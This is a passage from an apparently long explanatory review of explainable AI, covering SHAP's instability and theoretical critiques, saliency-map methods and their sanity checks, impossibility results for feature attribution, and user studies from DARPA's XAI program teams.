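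*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in its tests, but SHAP's explanations can still vary widely between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same input. In one example, based on German credit data, a model confidently refuses a loan to an applicant they call Alice. The top three reasons in the first run are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history, which leaves Alice unsure which to work on.

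The researchers used 100 background rows, the number common in SHAP's own tutorials, with four datasets and five kinds of model. They found this disagreement throughout, even for predictions made with very high confidence. The distance between two sets of scores, a common measure of stability, could be small even when the order of the top features changed. Better sampling made the scores differ less but left the rankings about as unstable. Summarizing the background data as clusters gave consistent results across runs, but those results could be far from the ones SHAP gives with the full dataset.

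More computing should help, since earlier research found that SHAP became steadier when the background data grew from 100 rows to 1,000. But the calculation is already slow. In the newer study, a single run of one setup with 9,000 credit records took about 24 hours on a specialized graphics processor. A bank that explains one refusal at a time could repeat the calculation and report only the reasons that appear every time.

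Explanations also depend on how the data is encoded. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed that routine choices, such as grouping a continuous feature into bands, can substantially change SHAP's scores while the trained model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) repeated this kind of test for both methods. Grouping changed the predicted class in at most 5.8 percent of cases, yet most inputs got materially different SHAP scores. Feature rankings barely moved, and rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than grouping did. A letter that lists reasons in order would therefore have been less affected than one that quotes the scores.

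### Applicants who could not exist

Filling in missing features from other people's records can create impossible inputs. Suppose the bank's network uses income, debts and the ratio of debts to income. If SHAP keeps an applicant's income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000 but borrows the ratio from someone else, the network may receive a ratio of 90 percent when the other figures make it 20 percent. No such applicant appeared in its training data, and its output is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. Kumar and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation depend on parts of the model unrelated to what it learned from the data. They also cite research showing that someone can build a biased model whose explanations look harmless.

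The alternative is to use the true conditional averages in Lundberg and Lee's definition, so that every filled-in applicant is realistic. This requires a good model of how all the features relate, which may be as hard to build as the original network. This approach can also give a score to a feature that the model never uses. If postcode predicts income, knowing the postcode changes the expected output even when the network ignores it. Some researchers call this a flaw, while others want it because it could reveal that a model is discriminating through a stand-in for race.

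With conditional averages, duplicating a feature can also change the scores, as Kumar and colleagues demonstrate. Suppose the bank's data contains a column C that is always identical to home ownership. The model's predictions for real applicants do not change, but there are now three players. The same arithmetic as before gives large debts a score of 0.33 instead of 0.30, while home ownership and its copy get about −0.017 each. Home ownership has gone from neutral to slightly favorable, and two auditors who disagreed about whether to count the copy would publish different numbers for the same model.

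*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, can give different scores to two perfectly redundant features if their averages differ in the background data.

### Do Shapley scores identify the features that matter?

Even with perfect sampling and independent features, a Shapley value may not match what people mean by importance. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output. For inputs of 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, although one input is a hundred times as large as the other.

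A positive score is also a poor guide to what to change. In another of their examples, the output is $2-(x-1)^2$, the average output is 0, and a person has $x=1$. The score for $x$ is +2, which suggests that raising $x$ would help, but the output is already at its maximum and any change to $x$ would lower it.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised a more basic objection in a series of papers that began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed. They showed that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has only two yes-or-no features.

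| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so most people would say that feature 1 decided the case. But the average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known, 1.25 with feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Learning feature 1 first raises the average by 0.25 and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its score is 0. Feature 2, which made no difference to this case, scores 0.25. Researchers have constructed similar examples for models with continuous inputs and smoothly changing outputs.

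One defense of Shapley values is that they measure something different from relevance. Feature 2 does matter to the model when feature 1 is 0, and its score accurately records how the expected output changes as someone learns the feature values. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defense, partly by quoting earlier researchers who promised that a feature with no influence on a prediction would score 0. The critics are more convincing when a person will act on the explanation. A feature is guaranteed a score of 0 only if it never changes the payoff in any combination, a much narrower guarantee than readers of a refusal letter would assume. However, the score isn't wrong as a description of how a prediction differs from the average.

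### Have researchers repaired the defects?

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing $v$, so that $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small model above, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0, which matches common sense. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these corrected scores. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical top-five lists).

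They concluded that there was essentially no correlation, but their averages varied by dataset. The overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, which has only four features, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Overlap seems to be low mainly where there are many features to choose from, which is also where people most need help.

The corrected scores can never be negative, so an applicant cannot use them to see which facts counted in their favor. For a complex network, nuSHAP also cannot check every possible input, so its "guarantee" holds only for the inputs it sampled. The experiment shows that the two definitions disagree, but not which one is more useful to a loan officer or an applicant.

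As of late 2026, researchers understand these defects well but have only partly fixed them. Repeated runs can reveal instability, and different definitions can remove particular misleading results, but every version still requires a choice about how to represent a missing feature. Cynthia Rudin, whose rule lists DARPA had cited, goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations at all.

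### How widely people use SHAP

SHAP remains widely used despite the criticism. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81 percent of the firms using AI used some explainability method. General rankings of feature importance were the most common, at 72 percent, followed by SHAP at 64 percent. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32 percent of uses, and SHAP is probably popular partly because TreeSHAP runs quickly on such models.

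In health research, the choice of explanation method varies by specialty. Of 22 studies of healthy lifestyles that used explanation methods, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME, according to *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*. Of 61 palliative care studies that reported an explanation method, 45 used plain feature rankings, nine used SHAP and one used LIME, according to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*.

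The original LIME and SHAP papers are among the most cited in machine learning. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing LIME in January 2025, and SHAP had more than 34,000 citations by May of that year. In May 2026 the Python package *shap* had 12.3 million downloads in 30 days, up from the 7.5 million a month that ClickHouse's *shap* page showed a year earlier. An unknown share of both download figures comes from automated systems that reinstall software.

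Scientists also use SHAP to look for new hypotheses about nature. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) identified 56 papers that used explainable AI in this way, 39 of them with SHAP. The search terms included "SHAP" and no other method by name, which must have raised its share. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rely on SHAP. Even an accurate SHAP score describes a model, so it is evidence about a disease or a chemical only if the model has learned how that disease or chemical works.

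## How do heat maps show what an image classifier responded to?

LIME can explain an image's classification by graying out patches of the image, but its explanation can be no finer than the patches. Scoring every pixel with SHAP is usually too slow, since even a 100-by-100-pixel photograph has 10,000 features. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers developed faster ways to make saliency maps, which show a score for each part of an image as a heat map over it.

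### The plain gradient

The simplest method scores a pixel by how much the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

$S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, say "dog", and $I_{ijk}$ is the amount of color $k$ (red, green or blue) in the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$. The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as that amount changes. For each pixel, the map keeps the largest of the three rates, ignoring their signs. A single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the values for every pixel.

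A gradient can miss an input that matters, because a network's output can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which suggests that $x$ does not matter, although the output depends only on $x$.

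### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Their solution, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, meaning an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method turns the baseline into the real photograph in small steps and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

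$F$ is the network's output, $x$ is the photograph and $x'$ is the baseline. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average gradient, and the factor in front is how much the pixel changes from the baseline to the photograph. Approximating the integral with 20 to 300 steps usually gets within 5 percent of the exact answer. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property, called completeness, is the same idea as SHAP's local accuracy.

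Suppose a tiny network multiplies two pixel values, so $F = x_1 x_2$, and the input is (2, 3). The gradient is (3, 2), because a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by three times as much, and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it by twice as much. These numbers describe sensitivity and don't divide up the output of 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients averages the gradient over the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at each point is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$, so the average is (1.5, 1). Multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives scores of (3, 3), which add up to 6.

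A different baseline gives a different answer for the same network and the same input:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to pick a baseline whose output is close to zero, but the baselines in the first and last rows both meet that condition and give $x_1$ completely different scores. They also wanted the baseline to carry no signal, and for photographs they chose a black image. A pixel that is black in the photograph already equals this baseline, so its score is always 0, and the map can't show that a network recognizes a woodpecker partly by its black feathers.

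Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the natural choice among methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that different sets of axioms do uniquely identify it. As with SHAP, such proofs do not determine which baseline to use.

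### Grad-CAM and coarse maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the baseline and worked with the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and the last convolutional layer tends to detect parts of objects. Grad-CAM weights that layer's feature maps by their gradients:

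$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. The weight $w_k$ is large if strengthening pattern $k$ would raise the score for the class. The heat map $L$ adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero, because those probably belong to other objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each animal covers that animal.

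The map is coarse. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's most persuasive use was finding a bias in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on image-search pictures in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. It was right 82 percent of the time on new images. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, and accuracy rose to 90 percent on a more balanced test set. They also compared the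 maps with the effect of covering patches of each image. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation but still weak evidence that the maps reflected what the network relied on.

### RISE and random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treated the network as a black box, in work that DARPA's program partly funded. Their method hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how confident the network remains:

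$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

$N$ is the number of random masks and $p$ is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ shows pixel $\lambda$ and 0 if it hides it, with values in between at the masks' soft edges. $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the network's confidence in the class given the masked image. A pixel gets a high score if the network tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. The masks start as grids of 7 by 7 cells, because hiding pixels one at a time can disrupt a network's predictions and would require far more masks.

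In a photograph of several sheep, one network reported both sheep and a cow. RISE's map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data had few black sheep. RISE's drawbacks are some noise in the maps and the amount of computation, since Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

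They also objected to grading heat maps by whether the bright area falls on the object. If a network identifies a car by the road under it, a faithful map should highlight the road, but it would get a low grade. They proposed two automatic tests instead. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

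On ResNet50, a widely used network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, where lower is better, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.122 for LIME. Its insertion score was also the best of the methods compared. These tests somewhat favor RISE, because both the method and the tests depend on how networks react to partly hidden images. Such images can also mislead a network, which may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon.

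### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classic tool that outlines sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector involves no trained network, so its output can't explain one, however plausible it looks. They proposed two tests:

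- **Model randomization.** Replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after.
- **Data randomization.** Shuffle the labels on the training images, train a new network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change substantially in both cases. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even after the researchers randomized the whole network. Integrated gradients had mixed results. Many of its scores changed sign, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

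This casts some doubt on an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, who showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had both labeled an image correctly. The workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable, but the maps were made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. The maps must have carried some information about which network was better, since the workers picked it, but the networks also had different architectures, which alone could have made the maps look different.

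### Do the sanity checks themselves work?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the results. If an image contains a single object, such as one handwritten digit, a trained and an untrained network might both respond to it, so similar maps would not be evidence against the method. They therefore built images that each combined an object from one group with an object from another, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each image by the object from the first group. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that an explanation should depend on the network, but thought the test might be too weak to separate good methods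 from bad ones.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems. The first is that random noise gets an excellent score, because the tests reward maps that change after randomization and two unrelated patches of noise have nothing in common. This gives noisy methods such as the plain gradient an unfair advantage.

The second problem is that randomizing some layers leaves much of a network's behavior intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. In their own tests, which blurred parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation did much better than either the plain gradient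 or integrated gradients.

Several members of this group had a stake in the outcome because they had invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which also scores poorly on randomization tests. Their mathematical point about noise is still valid. Their argument about surviving layers is less convincing for the fully randomized networks of Adebayo and colleagues, which had no trained layers left. Binder and colleagues recommended keeping randomization as a pass-or-fail test but not using it to rank the methods that pass. They also agreed with Sundararajan and Taly, who had replied earlier by showing that integrated gradients passes if the comparison accounts for the signs of the scores.

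Some recent work follows this advice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomization only as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the randomization test but drops the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a network's estimate of disease depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of methods can't be relied on to answer such questions. The result covers any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

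Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black (0). Network A's output always equals the brightness. Network B's output rises from 0 at black to 1.0 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls to 0.8 at a brightness of 0.8. Both networks output 0 for black and 0.8 for this pixel, so completeness requires the pixel's score to be 0.8 in both. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A's output and lowers B's, and the user can't tell from the score which network they have. Linearity extends the same argument to networks with many features.

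Bilodeau and colleagues put this in terms of a test that a user might base on the score. Its sensitivity is how reliably it detects a behavior, such as dependence on the watermark, and its specificity is how reliably it rules the behavior out when it is absent. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin achieves 50 percent on both, so no test that uses only the score can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include some inputs outside the neighborhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The family of possible networks must also be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the input with different behavior elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear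 models correctly.

This is a worst-case result, so users have no guarantee, but the scores may still be informative for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores predicted how raising a feature would affect the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method tested did about as well as guessing. The image experiments scored single pixels, which may be a little unfair to heat maps, since people read them by region.

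They recommended changing the feature and running the network again to test directly whether the network depends on it. This is slow, but they calculated that, for a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to detect more than 90 percent of the networks that depend on it, with no false alarms, as long as the network's output cannot change too abruptly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, as neighboring pixels usually are, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable. Equally accurate networks can then rely on different features, so faithful rankings have to differ from one network to another. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem.

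### Heat maps in medical imaging, 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods in medical imaging, where a plausible but unfaithful map can do harm. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a tumor will naturally assume that the network based its answer on the tumor. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) tested this assumption on a network that sorts brain scans into three classes. Extra training to make the network's Grad-CAM maps more consistent also made them fit the tumors better. Of three measures of faithfulness, however, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third did not change.

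*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, found that the results of faithfulness tests depend on how large the removed patches are, what replaces them, and whether the evaluator tracks the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that different methods produced markedly different maps for the same prediction about a retinal scan. In the same study, randomizing the network left RISE's maps nearly identical by one measure of similarity but changed the order of the most important patches. Larger networks don't reliably produce better explanations, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

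Heat maps are also used for models that answer questions about images. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests these maps by deleting the highlighted region and asking the question again, then deleting a random region of the same size for comparison. This is close to the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. The comparison matters because hiding even a part of the image that had no bearing on the original answer can change the model's answer.

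## What did the DARPA teams build, and what did their user studies find?

DARPA's teams made heat maps, but they also built systems that gave explanations as stories, dialogues, chosen examples and trees of possible futures. They tested many of these on people, with mixed results. Matt Turek, who led the program after Gunning, summarized the work in a July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Some of his conclusions go beyond what the experiments in the teams' papers support.

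By 2019, when Gunning and Aha described the program, the twelve teams had these approaches and first test problems:

| Lead institution | Approach | First test problems |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Extra networks that explain a deep network, and networks made of readable modules | Simulated driving, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model to learn which concepts cause its outputs, told as a story | Atari games, pedestrian detection |
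| University of California, Los Angeles | Graphs that break a scene or plan into parts, causes and goals, explained in dialogue | Robots in virtual reality, a driving game, networks of video cameras |
| Oregon State University | Reinforcement-learning agents, with an interface for testing them before use | Strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center | A readable layer of task knowledge between a drone's network and its operator | Simulated drone flights |
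| Carnegie Mellon University | More readable reinforcement learning, and ways to explain existing agents | Simulated tasks, the electrical grid, service robots, educational software |
| SRI International | Networks that point to the evidence for an answer and justify it in words | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Units inside a network matched to concepts such as "wheel", which then support an argument | Questions about images and video |
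| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that can answer complex queries efficiently | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that learn to mimic deep ones | News sites, social media, images |
| Rutgers University | Examples chosen to teach a user what a model has inferred | Images, text, film events |
| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | The psychology of explanation | None (it advised the developers and the evaluator) |

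### From an explanation to appropriate trust

The psychology team gave the developers a model of how explanations should help users. In this model, the system presents a decision and an explanation, and the explanation changes the user's mental model of the system. A more accurate mental model helps the user do the task better and move from any initial trust or mistrust to appropriate trust.

An evaluator can apply DARPA's measures at each step to find where an explanation fails. If an analyst likes the explanations but can't predict which videos the software will flag, the explanations have not improved her mental model of it. If she can predict this but makes no better decisions, the explanations may concern something that doesn't matter for her job.

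The team thought users also needed to explore a system's borderline cases, including inputs that fool neural networks, before they could judge when to doubt it. Mueller and colleagues recommended experiments in which people look for a system's bugs, because the search makes them work out explanations for themselves.

The model was deliberately simple. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, say it was meant to tell developers what to measure. They criticize it as a "spoon feeding" account in which the user receives an explanation and understands it, whereas real users piece together how a system works. Several of these researchers had been on the psychology team, so they were partly criticizing their own work.

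Their alternative is a Scorecard that ranks explanations by how much they support this effort:

1. The features the system looked at, as in a heat map.
2. Examples of cases it got right.
3. Examples of cases it got wrong.
4. The rules or reasoning behind its decisions.
5. The reasons for its failures.
6. A way for the user to change an input and see what happens.
7. An exchange in which the user's feedback improves the system and its explanations.

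Hoffman and colleagues scored 34 systems from published papers and found that many still offered only low-level explanations. The scoring takes some judgment, and two raters agreed only about half the time on their first attempt. A high score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, since a detailed explanation can still misdescribe the system's reasoning.

### The missing model and the missing common tests

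Nobody seems to have built the computational model of explanation that DARPA had wanted from the psychology team. William Clancey, a team member who had worked on MYCIN's explanations decades earlier, lists his contributions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. They include a literature review, recommendations for experiments, and a theory of explanation as exploration, but no computational model. The list covers only work that Clancey took part in, so it doesn't prove that nobody built one. The Scorecard is the closest known substitute, and people have to apply it by hand.

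The common test problems for the last 30 months don't seem to have materialized, at least in the form DARPA first planned. In papers from 2020 and 2021, Berkeley was testing a driving system, Rutgers was working on X-rays, and Oregon State was using a game it had built itself. Three teams had originally listed StarCraft II and four had listed questions about images, but they were not running one shared experiment, so their results are hard to compare.

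### Berkeley: explanations that change the answer

Berkeley's team, which included researchers at Boston University, used heat maps to correct a network's mistakes. When a network has to tell apart very similar things, such as 120 breeds of dog, the right label is often among its top guesses even when its first guess is wrong. On one set of dog photographs, the network's first guess was right 86.9 percent of the time, but the right answer was among its top five guesses 98.9 percent of the time. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Zoom*, tried to choose better among the top guesses by examining the evidence for each one:

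1. Take every training image that the network labels correctly, make a heat map for that label, and cut out a patch around the brightest point.
2. Black out that spot and repeat, up to twice, as long as the network still gets the image right.
3. Train a second network to recognize each class from the patches alone.
4. For a new image, make a heat map for each of the original network's top three labels, cut out patches in the same way, and let the second network estimate how well they fit that label.
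5. Add up the scores and choose the label with the highest total.

The total for label $c$ is

$$T_c = 0.4\,p_c + 0.3\,e_{c,0} + 0.2\,e_{c,1} + 0.1\,e_{c,2}$$

where $p_c$ is the original network's probability for the label and the three $e$'s are the second network's probabilities for its patches, starting with the most important patch. Suppose the original network gives a bird a 0.50 chance of being a yellow-throated vireo and a 0.40 chance of being a yellow-breasted chat. If the vireo's patches each score 0.3 and the chat's score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the totals are 0.38 and 0.54. The answer changes to the chat.

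| Image set | Original network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 89.1% |

Turek gives slightly lower figures for dogs (88.3 percent) and aircraft (88.9 percent). Accuracy improved by either set of figures, and for birds the method removed about 15 percent of the errors. It also improved a stronger network, from 86.5 to 87.7 percent on birds, when it considered five labels instead of three. Some of the improvement may come from taking a second, closer look at the image, which could help whether or not the heat maps were faithful.

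Turek concluded that the method confirms that the classifier is "looking in the correct locations", which is more than Bargal and colleagues tested. Guided Zoom checks whether the evidence for a label resembles the evidence behind correct answers in training. If the network had learned to recognize woodpeckers by the tree trunks behind them, the patches from training would show tree trunks, and a new picture of a tree trunk would pass the check. The experiment also did not test whether the heat maps help people, since no users took part.

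*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), another Berkeley project, did involve people. It describes a driving system that puts its observations into words before it acts. The system might write "the road is wet", convert this into the command "slow down", and use the command and the camera image to plan its path. It learned the links between observations and actions from 77 hours of driving videos in which online workers had described what the driver did and why.

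This is an improvement on DARPA's woodpecker example, because the words influence the driving. But they do not fully explain it, because the system also has the image and may respond to something the words leave out. The extra structure did not reduce accuracy. The system's median error in predicting a human driver's path over the next three seconds was 0.65 meters, compared with 1.35 meters for an earlier model that took commands in ordinary language.

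In a simulator, the system failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. It failed less often when Kim and colleagues gave it advice such as "the light is red". They also asked 20 people to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 5. According to the supplemental material, ten people saw only the car's behavior. The other ten also saw heat maps and written explanations, and then saw the car before and after it received advice. Explanations alone raised trust slightly, and the demonstration of advice raised it much more.

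Turek reported this as evidence that advice improves both safety and trust, but it is rather thin evidence for either. The safety result comes from a few simulated situations in which the advice practically told the car what to do. The people who saw the advice also saw the car drive better afterward, which is a good reason to trust it more, with or without explanations. The car had just failed to stop when people rated it, so the slight rise in trust from explanations alone may not have been an improvement. The study measured how much people trusted the car but not whether they trusted it at the right moments.

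### Rutgers: examples for radiologists

The Rutgers team explained a classifier by showing people examples from its training data. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a network that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. In pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse.

Their method, Bayesian Teaching, treats explanation as a teaching problem and looks for the few examples that would best lead a learner to the AI's conclusion:

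$$P_T(D \mid \Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta \mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

$\Theta$ is the conclusion to explain, here the network's diagnosis of one X-ray, and $D$ is a possible set of examples. $P_L(\Theta \mid D)$ is the chance that a learner who had seen only $D$ would reach the same diagnosis, and $P_T(D)$ represents any prior preference for certain kinds of sets. The result, $P_T(D \mid \Theta)$, measures how good a choice $D$ is for teaching.

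Folke and colleagues required each set of examples to contain four X-rays: a correct positive diagnosis, a correct negative one, a false alarm and a missed case. They drew 10,000 such sets at random and picked one that was almost certain to lead a simulated learner to the network's diagnosis. The simulated learner was a copy of the classifier's last step, which turns a probability for each pixel into a yes or no and has only four adjustable numbers. The examples were chosen mainly to teach that step, so a heat map of the pixel probabilities had to convey the rest.

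Seven radiology residents and a medical student took part. For each of eight X-rays, they made their own diagnosis, studied the four examples, looked at the heat map for that X-ray, and predicted what the AI would say. The AI was wrong on half of the X-rays. On average, the participants predicted six of its eight answers correctly, and no one predicted fewer than five. Their predictions tracked the AI's answers even after the researchers accounted for the participants' own diagnoses, so the participants were not just assuming that the AI would agree with them.

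Guessing would give four out of eight, so the result is encouraging, but no comparison group made predictions without explanations. The heat map also showed the pixel probabilities that the classifier uses to compute its answer, so a radiologist who saw a large bright area could make a good guess without learning anything from the examples.

A later part of the experiment did compare explanations that had examples and a heat map with explanations that had only the heat map. Participants now saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images.

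| | AI was correct | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant certified it | 46 | 25 |
| Participant declined | 18 | 39 |

The radiologists certified the AI in 72 percent of the cases where it was right and 39 percent of those where it was wrong, which is some sign of appropriate trust. But the examples used as explanations made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, the radiologists said they had agreed with the AI, so the examples had not alerted them to an error they were making too. Turek summarized the result by saying that radiologists could predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the examples were the reason.

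### Oregon State: no clear winner, then a procedure that worked

Researchers at Oregon State wanted to help people decide when to let an AI agent play a game for them. They ran a series of experiments, each responding to the disappointments of the last. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole series.

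It began with a simple strategy game in which an agent controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants were split among four conditions: no explanation, heat maps, reward bars, or both heat maps and reward bars. Reward bars come from a technique that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes. An agent of this kind estimates the total future reward, $Q(s,a)$, from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The researchers divided the reward into types and had the agent estimate each one separately:

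$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent expects to gain 60 points from damaging enemies in one area and lose 10 from damage to its own side, for a total of 50. In another area it expects to gain 80 and lose 50, for a total of 30. The bars show that the agent chose the first area because it was safer, even though the second offered more damage to the enemy.

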